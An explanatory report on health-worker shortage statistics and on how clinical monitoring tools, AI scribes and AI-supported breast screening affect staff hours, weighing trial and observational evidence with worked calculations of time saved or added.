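# Clinical staff shortages and AI monitoring: does it replace staff, stretch them or shift their work?

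## Staff shortages, monitoring work and the possible effects of automating it

Clinical monitoring means repeatedly collecting signs of a patient's condition, watching them, judging them and responding to them. Examples include a nurse measuring blood pressure around a ward and a night worker in a care home opening each bedroom door to check that the resident is in bed. Sensors, cameras and software can now do parts of this work. In remote patient monitoring, patients take readings at home, and a device, an app or a web form sends them to clinicians. An alert is a message from a monitoring system prompting a member of staff to look or act. AI triage is software that ranks or routes patients, requests or alerts by urgency.

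Hospitals, clinics and care homes that cannot find enough staff buy monitoring systems in the hope that fewer people can look after more patients. Many of these systems contain no machine learning. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a study for the AI Now Institute (a US research group critical of the AI industry), Wells and Park (2026) leave long-standing scoring tools out of their inventory of AI. One example is the Modified Early Warning Score, in which a nurse adds up points that experts fixed in advance for pulse, breathing and other signs. Other products are cameras through which a person watches patients remotely. Twenter (2026), in *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles*, reported that the share of nurses using AI daily has doubled to 32%, mainly for patient education, communication and administrative tasks rather than monitoring.

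### How large the shortages are, and how agencies count them

The best-known shortage figures come from the World Health Organization (WHO), the US government and England's National Health Service (NHS), and they measure different things.

The number of nurses in the world rose from 27.9 million in 2018 to 29.8 million in 2023, according to WHO's *Nursing workforce grows, but inequities threaten global health goals* (2025). WHO put the global shortage at 6.2 million nurses in 2020 and 5.8 million in 2023, and expects it to be 4.1 million in 2030, according to the text of the release reprinted by DevelopmentAid. The shortage is measured against a 2013 benchmark of 27.5 nurses per 10,000 people, as the British Journal of Nursing article *Global issues that are close to home* notes. Dividing 29.8 million nurses by roughly 8.1 billion people gives about 37 per 10,000, well above the benchmark,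 so the shortage exists because nurses are unevenly spread between countries. By 2030, nearly 70% of it will be in WHO's African and Eastern Mediterranean regions, up from 58% in 2020, according to Down To Earth's *New WHO report warns of worsening global nursing shortage* (2025). Countries above the benchmark, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, are not counted in the 5.8 million, even if their wards are understaffed.

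In *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2023-2038* (2025), the US Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) uses a simulation of the health workforce to project the supply of nurses and the demand for them. It counts in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. HRSA projects a supply of 3.03 million registered nurses in 2028 against a demand of 3.30 million, a shortage of 8%. The shortage narrows to 3%, or 108,960 full-time posts, by 2038. Licensed practical nurses, who have shorter training, face a much larger shortage, with supply meeting only 70% of demand in 2038. For nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can diagnose and prescribe, HRSA projects a large surplus. The projections also vary by location. In 2028 the registered nurse shortage would be 24% outside metropolitan areas and 5% within them. In 2038 California would lack 22% of the registered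 nurses it needs, while Wyoming would have 79% more than it needs.

HRSA's projections depend heavily on how it defines demand. Its *Health Workforce Projections Dashboard* defines demand as the number of workers needed to provide the care people will actually use, given their habits and their ability and willingness to pay. Someone who needs a doctor but cannot afford one therefore adds little to demand. For many occupations, HRSA also assumes that supply and demand were roughly in balance in the base year, so the projections leave out any shortage that already existed. HRSA runs separate scenarios to show how much demand would rise if, for example, everyone used care at the rate of people with insurance.

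HRSA projects a shortage of 70,610 full-time equivalent primary care physicians by 2038 in its *State of the Primary Care Workforce 2025* (2025). It designates a primary care shortage area where there are at least 3,500 people per provider, or 3,000 in high-need communities, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Primary care provider gaps ranked by state* (2026). The number of these areas rose from 7,718 in 2024 to 8,467 in 2025. About 92 million people lived in one in December 2025, according to HRSA's *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025).

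At the end of June 2026, the NHS in England had 100,326 vacancies, or 6.7% of its workforce, according to NHS England's *NHS Vacancy Statistics England, April 2015* (2026). The rate was 5.3% for registered nurses (23,046 posts) and 5.6% for doctors (9,390 posts), and both had fallen over the year. These figures come from NHS trusts, which run hospitals, mental health and community services, and they exclude general practices. NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, defines a vacancy as the gap between funded posts and the permanent or fixed-term staff in them. Agency or other temporary workers may therefore be covering a vacant post, but NHS England does not know how often this happens. The NHS payroll system, another of NHS England's sources, undercounts vacancies, probably most of all for nurses, because one open post in it can represent several hires.

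Vacancy rates count only funded posts, so they fall when employers fill posts or stop funding them. In July 2026 new nursing graduates in England could not apply for at least a third of entry-level nursing jobs, and some who had qualified in 2024 were still looking for a post, according to the Royal College of Nursing's *Nurses ‘stacking shelves’* (2026). In the same union's survey of more than 13,000 nursing staff, a quarter said registered nurse numbers were so far below what was required that patients faced a high risk of harm, as reported in Clinical Services Journal's *Nursing leader warns collapsing nurse growth and rising complexity a ‘deadly mix’*. Low vacancy rates can therefore exist alongside jobless graduates and thinly staffed wards. Similarly, the vacancy rate in English social care, which includes care homes, is the lowest in a decade, but the sector will need an extra 410,000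 workers by 2040, according to Healthcare Management's *Social care vacancy rate falls to decade low but challenges ahead*.

There are at least two kinds of shortage. WHO's benchmark measures need, so it counts a missing nurse whether or not anyone would pay her. A vacancy rate covers only the nurses an employer has budgeted for but failed to attract at the pay and conditions on offer. HRSA's model falls somewhere between because it estimates demand. NIHCM's *Addressing Health Care Workforce Shortages* (2025) defines demand, in the economic sense, as reflecting the willingness of patients or payers to buy care.

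### Too few nurses, or too few jobs that nurses will take

Nurses' unions in the United States deny that there is a nursing shortage. The largest, National Nurses United, makes this case in *There is No Nurse Shortage* (2026). In May 2025 the country had 4.91 million registered nurses with active licences, of whom 3.76 million were working as registered nurses and 1.15 million were not. Semuels (2026), in the Time article *Stop Saying There's a Nursing Shortage*, also counts practical nurses and puts the gap at well over two million. The union calls this a retention crisis, in which nurses leave because hospitals run their wards with too few staff. Wells and Park also argue that there is no shortage of nurses, and note that health care leads US job growth and that health and social assistance account for nearly 15% of employment.

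The licence count is the weakest part of this case. It includes nurses who teach, manage, have retired or fallen ill, or live far from any vacancy. Totals also differ between sources. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Hospital as a Site of Struggle*, another critique of the plan to solve the shortage through automation, uses a figure of 5.6 million licensed registered nurses, about 700,000 more than the union's.

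Surveys of nurses are better evidence. National Nurses United cites a February 2026 analysis of more than 4,000 registered nurses in ten states who had left hospital jobs within the previous five years. They named adequate staffing most often (65%) as a factor likely to bring them back. The union and Semuels both cite research by Karen Lasater of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues, which found that nurses on medical and surgical wards had an average of 5.7 patients each before the pandemic and 6.0 after it. The share who said there were too few staff rose from 57% to 67%. The union and Semuels describe different samples for these figures (Pennsylvania hospitals in one account, New York and Illinois in the other), so it is unclear how widely they apply.

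The union's main example is California, which has required minimum nurse-to-patient ratios since 2004. In a survey published in 2015, median staff turnover in California hospitals was 3.2%, against 8.7% in New York and 21.9% in Texas. The union says vacancies were lower in California too, but by its own figures the state's vacancy rate (6.9%) was higher than New York's (5.9%). HRSA also projects that California will have the largest shortage of any state in 2038. The ratios seem to have helped more with keeping nurses in their jobs than with having enough nurses for the population.

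The evidence on the other side comes from HRSA and the nursing schools. The *Nursing Shortage factsheet* from the American Association of Colleges of Nursing (AACN) includes the worldwide figure of 5.8 million, which has no bearing on whether American hospitals lack applicants. HRSA's projections are more serious evidence, but they conflict with the union's account less than the headlines suggest. HRSA assumes that past patterns of leaving the profession will continue, so its supply figure already includes the departures that the union blames on hospitals. The projected gap in 2028 is about 267,000 full-time posts. If the union's 1.15 million worked full time and lived where the gaps are, a little under a quarter of them could fill the 2028 gap, and a tenth could fill the 2038 gap.

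Employment figures are also inconclusive. HRSA reports that the number of employed registered nurses rose by 9.4% between 2020 and 2024, to 3.28 million, while the number of practical nurses fell by 6%. The health care industry employed nearly 18 million people in 2024, more than any other private sector. These figures seem inconsistent with a collapse in the supply of nurses, but demand is also growing. People aged 65 and over made up 17% of the US population in 2022 and are projected to make up about 23% by 2050.

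The dispute matters to a hospital considering a monitoring system. If nurses leave because the job has become too heavy, a system that lightens the work may keep some of them, while one that adds alerts and screens may drive others out and worsen the shortage.

### The steps of monitoring

Monitoring is easier to analyse as a sequence of five steps. Different people do them, and products differ in which steps they cover.

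| Step | On a hospital ward | For a patient at home | What a device or software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | A nursing assistant or nurse measures pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and oxygen every few hours | The patient or a relative uses a cuff, scales or a questionnaire | Measure continuously with a patch, bed sensor or connected cuff |
| Watch | Nurses between rounds; for some heart patients, technicians at a screen | Often nobody between appointments | Scan every reading, or let one person watch many patients by camera |
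| Judge | A registered nurse, then a doctor if she is worried | The nurse or doctor who sees the reading | Apply a fixed threshold, a points score or a model trained on past patients |
| Respond | The nurse treats the patient, calls a doctor or summons an emergency team | A nurse telephones; a doctor changes the medicine | Send a message, but seldom give the care itself |
| Record | The nurse or assistant enters readings and actions in the patient's record | Clinic staff, or the patient in an app | Copy readings into the record, or draft a note |

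Automation tends to begin with collecting data, which is repetitive and easy to specify. Responding is the least automated step. A patient who is short of breath still needs someone to sit him up and give him oxygen, so staff must be available to do this.

A device that takes over one step of monitoring can add work at another. In an illustrative ward of 28 patients, staff take a full set of readings from each patient four times a day. At five minutes a set, the 112 sets take a little over nine hours of staff time a day. The hospital then replaces these rounds with wearable sensors that send a reading from each patient every five minutes, or 8,064 readings a day. If 1% of readings set off an alert and a nurse needs three minutes to deal with each, the alerts take about four hours a day and the ward saves staff time. If 3% do, they take about twelve hours and the ward needs more staff time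 than before. The break-even point is about 2.3%. These figures exclude the time needed to fit and charge the sensors and replace those that fall off.

The time saved on monitoring rounds and the time spent on alerts may also belong to different staff. An assistant on a fairly low wage may do the rounds, whereas an alert usually needs a registered nurse and interrupts her other work. Rounds also let staff see the patient. While taking a pulse, a nurse may notice that a patient is grey or confused, or has not touched his lunch. If a sensor replaces the visit, whoever assesses the patient has more readings but less of the information that comes from seeing him.

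### Four possible effects on staff

What happens to the staff can take four forms, and a single system can produce several of them at once.

Substitution means that the same care takes fewer paid staff hours. Suppose a hospital pays four assistants to sit with four patients who are likely to fall, one each, through an eight-hour night, then replaces them with one person who watches four cameras. If the patients are as safe as before, the same care takes eight paid hours instead of 32. Hospitals in Ohio and New York have already cut jobs in patient monitoring.

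Automated monitoring stretches staff when the same working hours cover more patients or give each patient more care. For example, if a bed sensor counts breathing overnight, the night team can skip one of its rounds and use the hour to turn patients at risk of pressure sores. Nobody loses a job and the wage bill does not change. Care providers that cannot recruit enough staff, such as Japanese nursing homes, have the most to gain.

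Shifting means moving work from one group to another, such as from doctors to nurses, from the ward to a remote team, or from staff to patients. It does not require advanced technology. Ariana Lucio, a nurse in El Paso, Texas, told Semuels that her hospital had abolished the unit clerk's post and that nurses on her ward now answer the phones and do the clerk's other tasks. The same hospital relies increasingly on virtual sitters, who watch patients through a screen from outside the room and can talk to them. If a patient ignores the sitter and climbs out of bed, only someone on the ward can go to help.

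Added work is a rise in total staff hours per patient because the system has created new tasks. Wells and Park open with a fictional night shift that they assembled from the experiences of real nurses. While the main character is with one patient, an alert from a virtual nurse, a registered nurse who works remotely by video, calls her away to another. Later she checks AI-written chart summaries and orders for errors. A composite like this can illustrate the added tasks, but it cannot show how many hours they take or whether the tools save as many elsewhere.

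Whether a monitoring scheme seems to replace staff or shift their work depends on whose hours are counted. The camera scheme in El Paso may look like substitution if only the ward's own staff hours are counted, since virtual sitters now do some of the watching that bedside sitters used to do. It could instead look like shifted work, or even added work, once the hours of the remote watchers and of the nurses who rush to the bedside are included.

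### Why automation can raise or lower the number of jobs

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give a general account of these effects, most accessibly in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and the employer uses either a worker or a machine for each one. Automation means that machines become able to do tasks that people used to do. This displaces workers from those tasks and by itself reduces demand for labour.

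Two other effects increase demand for workers. When a machine does some tasks more cheaply, the service costs less to provide, so people buy more of it and the employer needs more workers for the tasks that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. New technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, which increases the need for workers again. Workers fare worst when a technology is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it displaces just as many people but saves little money to pay for expansion.

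A clinic's total staff hours equal its number of patients multiplied by the staff hours each one takes. For example, a clinic that follows 1,000 patients at two hours each per year needs 2,000 hours. If remote monitoring removes half an hour of check-ups per patient and adds six minutes of dealing with alerts, each patient takes 1.6 hours. With 1,000 patients, the clinic would then need 1,600 hours and could cut a fifth of its staff time. With 1,250 patients, it would need all 2,000 hours again, and with more than that it would have to hire.

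The outcome therefore depends on whether there are another 250 patients. In many industries, a lower price would bring in more customers. But in health care, patients often pay little or nothing at the point of use, and are held back by queues or the lack of a nearby doctor. England's NHS waiting list stood at 7.38 million in September 2026, Healthcare Management reported, and tens of millions of Americans live in areas that HRSA has designated as short of primary care. Where so many people are already waiting, staff can spend the hours a device frees on new patients, so stretching staff is more likely than cutting jobs.

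Nursing hours freed by automated monitoring may not go to treating more patients. Patients on a waiting list add to the demand for nurses only when somebody pays for their treatment, and England has both unemployed nursing graduates and a waiting list in the millions. A trust under pressure to save money can use the freed hours to cut its wage bill and leave the waiting list as it was. A clinic with a fixed number of funded appointments may be unable to take on extra patients even if its nurses have the time.

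## How saved staff time is measured, and how the measures mislead

A hospital can use saved nursing time to care for more patients or reduce its wage bill only if the time was actually saved. Whether it seems to have been saved often depends on the method of measurement. Some of the best evidence on this comes from outside patient monitoring, from AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's note, and from software that sorts breast screening images. Researchers have tested both of these machine-learning tools in randomised trials.

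### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How heavy or hurried the work feels | How long the work takes |
| Observer with a stopwatch | The length of each task during the observed visits | Nights, quiet days and work done out of sight; staff may also work faster when watched |
| Electronic record log | Time a user is active in the patient record | Talking, walking, lifting and anything else away from the screen |
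| Standard appointment length | The number of appointments multiplied by a fixed time | Appointments that run short or long |
| Count of alerts or tasks | How many there were | How long each took and what it interrupted |
| Headcount | The number of people employed | The hours each person works |
| Paid hours per patient | Payroll hours divided by patients | Unpaid overtime, contractors on another budget and patients' own time |

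Doctors' impressions of how much time they save can differ widely from what is logged. For *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), asked 252 doctors whether an AI scribe had shortened their paperwork, then compared the answers with the time logged in their record system. Of the doctors, 86.5% thought it had, and logged time did fall on average, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled clinic hour. But individual doctors' reports did not reliably match their logged savings. A doctor whose logged time had not changed had a 31% predicted chance of reporting a significant saving, compared with 42.5% for one who had saved 20 minutes an hour. The researchers suspect that having less to remember feels like saving time.

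Clinicians also tend to overestimate how long paperwork takes, often by as much as twofold, according to earlier research cited in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*. Questionnaires can still help a hospital keep its nurses, but it can't use the answers to work out how many to employ.

Logs don't depend on what staff remember, but researchers have to clean them. Norway's breast screening database times each radiologist from opening a woman's file to recording a score. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, found readings that apparently lasted from zero seconds to 4 hours and 47 minutes. They assumed that a radiologist who took more than ten minutes had been interrupted or had forgotten to log out. Dropping those readings, only 0.6% of the total, lowered the average reading time from 48 seconds to 41.

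For their main estimate, Hovda and her colleagues assumed a standard time of one minute per reading instead of using the logged times, because radiologists do some of the work outside the logged interval. This standard time is almost 50% longer than the logged average, and it increases any saving calculated from it by the same proportion. A Dutch heart failure study, covered in the next section, also used standard consultation times.

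Timing one part of a job can mislead even when the timing is accurate. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation of primary care visits, doctors spent 329 seconds on documentation without an AI scribe and 100 seconds with one. The whole encounter took 923 seconds without the scribe and 861 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors spent some of the saved time scrolling through the draft and waiting for the software to produce it.

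Counts of alerts have the opposite weakness, as they cover everything but don't show how long each task took. *Describing digital nursing work in a remote patient monitoring application* (Austin, Karlsen and colleagues, 2026) examines the log of a Norwegian app that flags patients' readings when they cross set safety limits. The researchers sorted 677 logged items by type of work. About 61% were technical or operational, mostly clearing notifications. Dismissing a notice about a missing weight and phoning a breathless patient each count as one item. The researchers report how long notifications waited for a response (27 hours on average) but not how long nurses spent on them. The study covered only seven patients, and one of the researchers works for the app's vendor.

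Headcounts are even cruder, because a care home that replaces two full-time workers with three half-time ones has more staff but fewer hours. Some of the evidence on Japanese nursing homes consists of headcounts without hours. Paid hours per patient is the closest measure of whether staff are being replaced, but it can mislead if an employer moves work to a contractor, because payroll hours then fall while the contractor's staff do the work.

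### From minutes to posts

The net effect of a monitoring system on a ward's working time can be written as a short formula:

Net minutes saved per shift = n(s − a·t) − k

Here n is the number of patients, s the minutes of routine work the system saves on each, a the number of alerts per patient, t the minutes each alert takes, and k the fixed time that staff spend on the system, such as charging sensors and logging in.

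Take an invented ward with 20 patients and five nurses on a 12-hour shift. Sensors save ten minutes of measuring per patient. Each patient sets off two alerts, each alert takes six minutes, and the fixed work takes 20 minutes. The alerts cost 12 minutes per patient against ten saved, so the ward loses 40 minutes on its patients and another 20 on the fixed work:

20 × (10 − 2 × 6) − 20 = −60

If the hospital halves the number of alerts, the ward gains an hour:

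20 × (10 − 1 × 6) − 20 = +60

The ward neither gains nor loses staff time at one and a half alerts per patient. A study that measured only the routine work would report a saving of 200 minutes a shift in both cases.

Small measurement errors can also cause much larger errors in the estimated gain. Suppose an observer records a routine saving of ten minutes per patient when the true figure is eight. With one alert per patient, the ward's true gain is 20 minutes rather than 60, so correcting one input by a fifth cuts the result by two-thirds.

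Even if the ward saves the full hour, managers would find it hard to cut a post. Each of the five nurses gains 12 minutes, or 1.7% of the shift, in short stretches between other tasks. Twelve such wards would have to pool their gains to free a single 12-hour shift, and no nurse can work one hour on each of 12 wards. A hospital that staffs one nurse for every four patients would still need five nurses on this ward. The nurses are more likely to use the time to take a break on schedule, talk longer with a patient or work less overtime, all of which may be worth having. Managers can cut posts more easily when a system takes over most of one person's job, as when a single remote watcher replaces several bedside sitters.

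### Common flaws in the studies

Many studies compare staff time before and after a system arrives, with no control group. Staff may get quicker, managers may change the forms or the season may change over the same period, and any of these can look like an effect of the system. The review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which average note time fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among users of an AI scribe, and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among non-users in the same setting. A before-and-after study of the users alone would have found a saving of 30 seconds per visit, but that was only 12 seconds more than the non-users saved.

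A control group helps only if it resembles the monitored group. Doctors tend to offer monitoring to the patients who worry them most. Those patients phone more and go into hospital more often, so comparing them with everyone else can make monitoring seem to create work. Comparing monitored patients with their own past often makes monitoring seem to save work, because a patient who joins a scheme after a crisis will usually need less care three months later with or without it. Staff who choose to use a tool may also differ from those who don't. The UCSF study covered 310 doctors who chose to adopt the scribe early, out of about 1,658 who could have, and they may have been the ones who struggled most with paperwork.

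Short follow-up is another weakness. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, researchers surveyed 263 clinicians before they started using an AI scribe and again after 30 days. Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, and the clinicians estimated that they spent 0.90 fewer hours on documentation outside working hours. The study had no control group, and several authors disclosed ties to Abridge, which makes AI scribes, according to HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout*. Thirty days leaves little time for the novelty to wear off, or for managers to fill the spare minutes with more patients. Short follow-up can also understate a benefit, since staff may still be learning the software. Vendor ties give authors a reason to prefer a flattering measure, although they don't make a result wrong.

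Studies of a clinic's own staff also tend to miss other people's time. If 100 patients each spend five minutes a day taking readings at home, together they do more than eight hours of work a day. A clinic whose nurses save two hours a day on check-ups would still report a gain. Studies can also leave out the hours of remote staff, like the virtual sitters in El Paso, especially if a contractor employs them.

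Finally, hospitals and vendors sometimes present a calculated saving as if it had been observed. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, University of Chicago researchers report that AI scribe users spent 2.4 fewer minutes in the record per appointment than a control group. A UChicago Medicine news article, *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection*, suggests multiplying that saving by 20 patients a day, which would give 48 minutes. But the groups did not differ in appointment length, appointments per month or time spent documenting after hours. The 48 minutes may have gone into other work during the day, or may never have added up to a usable block.

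### Breast screening, where the work is easy to count

Saved staff time is unusually easy to measure in mammography screening because each reading of a woman's images is a separate, recorded task. In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every woman's images. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which images need both readers.

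*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 105,934 women, randomly assigned to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software sent images to one or two radiologists according to estimated risk and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. They called back 1,110 women for further tests with AI and 1,027 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Public and charitable money paid for the trial.

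The fall in readings matters because the final results show that radiologists did not miss more cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with standard reading, and cleared healthy women just as reliably.

This is good evidence of stretching, since less reading produced better screening. But the 44% cut in readings has a much smaller effect on posts, because each reading takes so little time. At the Norwegian allowance of one minute each, the 48,444 readings avoided would have taken about 807 hours. The 83 extra call-backs, at the Norwegian estimate of an hour each, would offset 83 of those hours. Hovda and her colleagues count 1,260 hours in a radiologist's working year, so the trial's AI group would have saved a little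 over half a year of one radiologist's time, across four sites and some 20 months of recruitment.

Their own estimate for Norway is similarly modest. The country's 16 breast centres had 70.7 full-time radiologist posts in 2024, of which 6.5 went to reading screening images. If AI replaced one of the two readers for every woman, it would free about 3.3 posts, or 4.5% of the radiologists' total work. Radiologists spend most of their time on other work, including women with symptoms and those called back after screening. If AI raised the share of women called back from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take 4.6 posts, more than the software had freed. MASAI gives little reason to expect such a rise, because its call-back rate went only from 1.9% to 2.1%. The calculation also omits the time that radiologists, physicists and IT staff, who are often scarce too, would need to test and maintain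 the software.

At least one radiologist still read every screen in the trial, and its lead author does not think the results support replacing staff, according to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026).

### AI scribes, where felt and logged savings differ

Two randomised trials published in 2025 measured both the time doctors spent on notes and how they felt about their work. In one of them, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla or work as usual for two months.

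According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors given the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49. The control group's time also fell by 18 seconds, so only about 23 seconds a note can be attributed to Nabla, or less than eight minutes over 20 patients. Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so the saving may have been larger where they did use it. Doctors given DAX, another AI scribe, showed no significant saving compared with the control group.

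In questionnaires that scored task load from 0 to 400, doctors with DAX scored about 40 points lower than the control group. Those with Nabla scored about 32 points lower, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. DAX therefore did at least as well as Nabla on felt workload, even though only Nabla had a detectable time saving. The doctors knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. They may also find it easier to correct a draft than to write a note from memory, even if both take the same time.

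In the other trial, at the University of Wisconsin's health system, 66 clinicians received an AI scribe from Abridge at one of three randomly assigned dates over 24 weeks. Burnout fell by 20%, time in notes fell by 21 minutes and after-hours work fell by 30 minutes, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, explain that adjusting the logs to a standard working day had created some extreme after-hours values. When they removed the top 3% of observations, the after-hours saving shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. After a similar check, the saving in note time was still about 20 minutes.

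UW Health's publicity article *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports a larger saving in documentation time, 30 minutes a day. That number matches the original after-hours figure, not the saving in notes.

In a larger, non-randomised study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes at five US academic centres with 6,772 who did not. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the health record overall. The researchers suggest that clinicians spend part of the saving on other record work, such as checking old notes and answering messages. The gap is consistent with this, but it is small and the estimates overlap. After-hours work did not change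 significantly. Adopters saw about one extra patient every two weeks, although none of the centres required them to see more.

Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, thinks savings of this size are unlikely to fully explain the drop in burnout found in earlier studies, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. A hospital could reasonably buy an AI scribe to make its doctors' work more bearable, but if it books more patients to pay for the software, the extra work may cancel out that benefit.

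Measures of doctors' time miss the clearest effect on staffing, which is AI replacing human scribes, because the scribes' hours do not appear in the doctors' logs. Before AI scribes, some doctors had human scribes who listened in remotely and wrote the notes. Afshar and Baumann report that as the Wisconsin system extended the software beyond the trial, the number of its clinicians using remote scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million.

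Some of the scribes' work may also move to the doctor. In one emergency department, doctors spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes section with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. An AI scribe saves the doctor a little time compared with typing alone, but it can take more of the doctor's time than a human scribe while costing the hospital less.

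### Dialysis, where two computer systems became one

A study of home dialysis is closer to the monitoring systems in the other cases. In automated peritoneal dialysis, a machine at the patient's home pumps fluid into the abdomen and drains it again to remove waste from the blood. Three clinics in Colombia already used a platform called Sharesource, which sends the machine's data to clinic staff, but staff had to check Sharesource and the patient's medical record separately and copy information between them. The clinics linked the two and added a dashboard that flags patients by fixed criteria, such as missed treatments or high blood pressure, rather than by machine learning.

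In *From Remote Monitoring to Actionable Care* (Rivera, Vesga and colleagues, 2026), an observer timed nine nurses and six kidney specialists for about two weeks before the change and two weeks after it. Nurse consultations fell from 34 to 26 minutes per patient, and specialist consultations fell from 31 to 25.

Remote monitoring cannot explain these reductions, because the clinics were using it in both periods. The study tests the effect of linking the two systems, and the link directly accounts for only part of the time saved. After the systems were linked, the time nurses spent reviewing Sharesource data fell from 4.4 to 2.0 minutes per patient, which explains 2.4 of the eight minutes saved. For specialists, shorter reviews explain 1.5 of the six minutes saved.

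Less copying and searching could account for some of the rest, but probably not much, judging by the study's own figures. The observer classed each activity as useful to the patient's care or as potential waste, such as duplicate paperwork. Useful work made up 90% of nurses' consultation time before the change and 94% after it. Given the consultation lengths, this means waste fell from about 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and useful work from about 30.6 to 24.4. If reviewing the readings counted as useful work, doing it faster would explain part of that drop. The remaining minutes could reflect simpler cases, staff who worked faster under observation, or shorter conversations with patients.

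The study cannot separate these explanations because it had no control group, and its one observer knew the study's purpose and which phase it was in. The researchers acknowledge that being watched may have led staff to work differently and inflated the savings. Most of them work for Vantive, formerly the kidney care business of Baxter, the company behind Sharesource.

The nurses rated the new module 4.8 out of 7 for saving time, while the specialists, who had saved fewer minutes, rated it 5.7. The nurses rated it 2.7 for helping them decide which patients to see first, and the specialists rated it 6.7.

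Consultations were also only part of the work. While following 287 patients, the clinics recorded 463 staff-initiated contacts and 159 early visits to deal with problems the monitoring had picked up. Saving eight minutes of nursing time on one consultation per patient would free about 38 hours. If each early visit took a nurse 26 minutes, those visits would take about 69 hours. The researchers give no comparable counts from before the link, so some of these visits might have happened anyway. Some may also have prevented longer visits later. Building and testing the link took a year, and nobody recorded the staff hours involved.

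## Remote follow-up of heart patients

In heart failure the heart pumps too weakly, and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. A patient may gain weight for days before becoming breathless enough to need hospital treatment. Heart clinics use remote monitoring to notice the change early and adjust the medicine while the patient is still at home. They also expect it to save time, since a nurse can check readings on a screen instead of seeing the patient in person.

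### Extra work for nurses in a Dutch clinic

About half of Dutch hospitals monitor heart failure patients remotely. In *Real-World Impact of Remote Patient Management on Care Consumption and Care Time*, Nieuwenhuys, van Leunen and colleagues (2026) measured how this affected staff time at Máxima Medical Centre in Veldhoven, which began remote monitoring in 2018. The hospital wanted fewer readmissions and deaths, and less work for nurses and cardiologists.

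Each day, patients entered their blood pressure, heart rate and weight in a web application and answered four questions about symptoms such as shortness of breath. The software compared these entries with fixed thresholds for each patient and used no machine learning. If a reading crossed a threshold, an alert prompted the patient to phone a specialist heart failure nurse during set hours. The nurses also reviewed the data themselves, phoned patients, consulted cardiologists and adjusted medicines. In return, the hospital planned to cut routine cardiologist appointments from one every three months to one every six.

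The researchers followed 131 newly referred patients for a year. At Máxima, 34 had remote monitoring and 64 had usual care. The other 33 had usual care at Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, which followed the same regional guidelines but did not yet monitor heart failure patients remotely.

| Consultation minutes per patient in the first year | Máxima, monitored | Máxima, usual care | Catharina, usual care |
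|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, remote monitoring | 141.5 | none | none |
| Nurse, other phone calls | 43.7 | 68.1 | 66.1 |
| Nurse, in person | 48.1 | 53.1 | 47.0 |
| Nurse, all | 233.2 | 121.2 | 113.0 |
| Cardiologist | 32.9 | 37.7 | 30.8 |
| Nurse and cardiologist | 266.2 | 158.9 | 143.8 |

The paper's abstract gives 233 minutes as the total for monitored patients, but this counts only nurses' time. Compared with usual care at the same hospital, monitoring took about 141 minutes of nursing time per patient and saved about 29 minutes of other nurse consultations. Cardiologists spent about five minutes less on each monitored patient, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and readmissions did not differ significantly. Monitoring therefore added work, since nurses' time rose and no one else's clearly fell.

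The researchers suspect that the hospital added monitoring to its existing care instead of replacing part of it. The protocol let clinicians depart from the new schedule when they thought a patient needed it, and cardiologists kept seeing monitored patients about as often as before.

Nurses spent much of the extra time getting patients started. A nurse visited each patient at home to explain the system, which took 60 to 120 minutes, not counting travel. That is between half and all of the 112-minute gap in nursing time at Máxima. If nothing else changed in a patient's second year, monitoring would take nurses anywhere from slightly less time than usual care to about 50 minutes more. A one-year study therefore overstates the yearly nursing time for patients who stay in the scheme for years.

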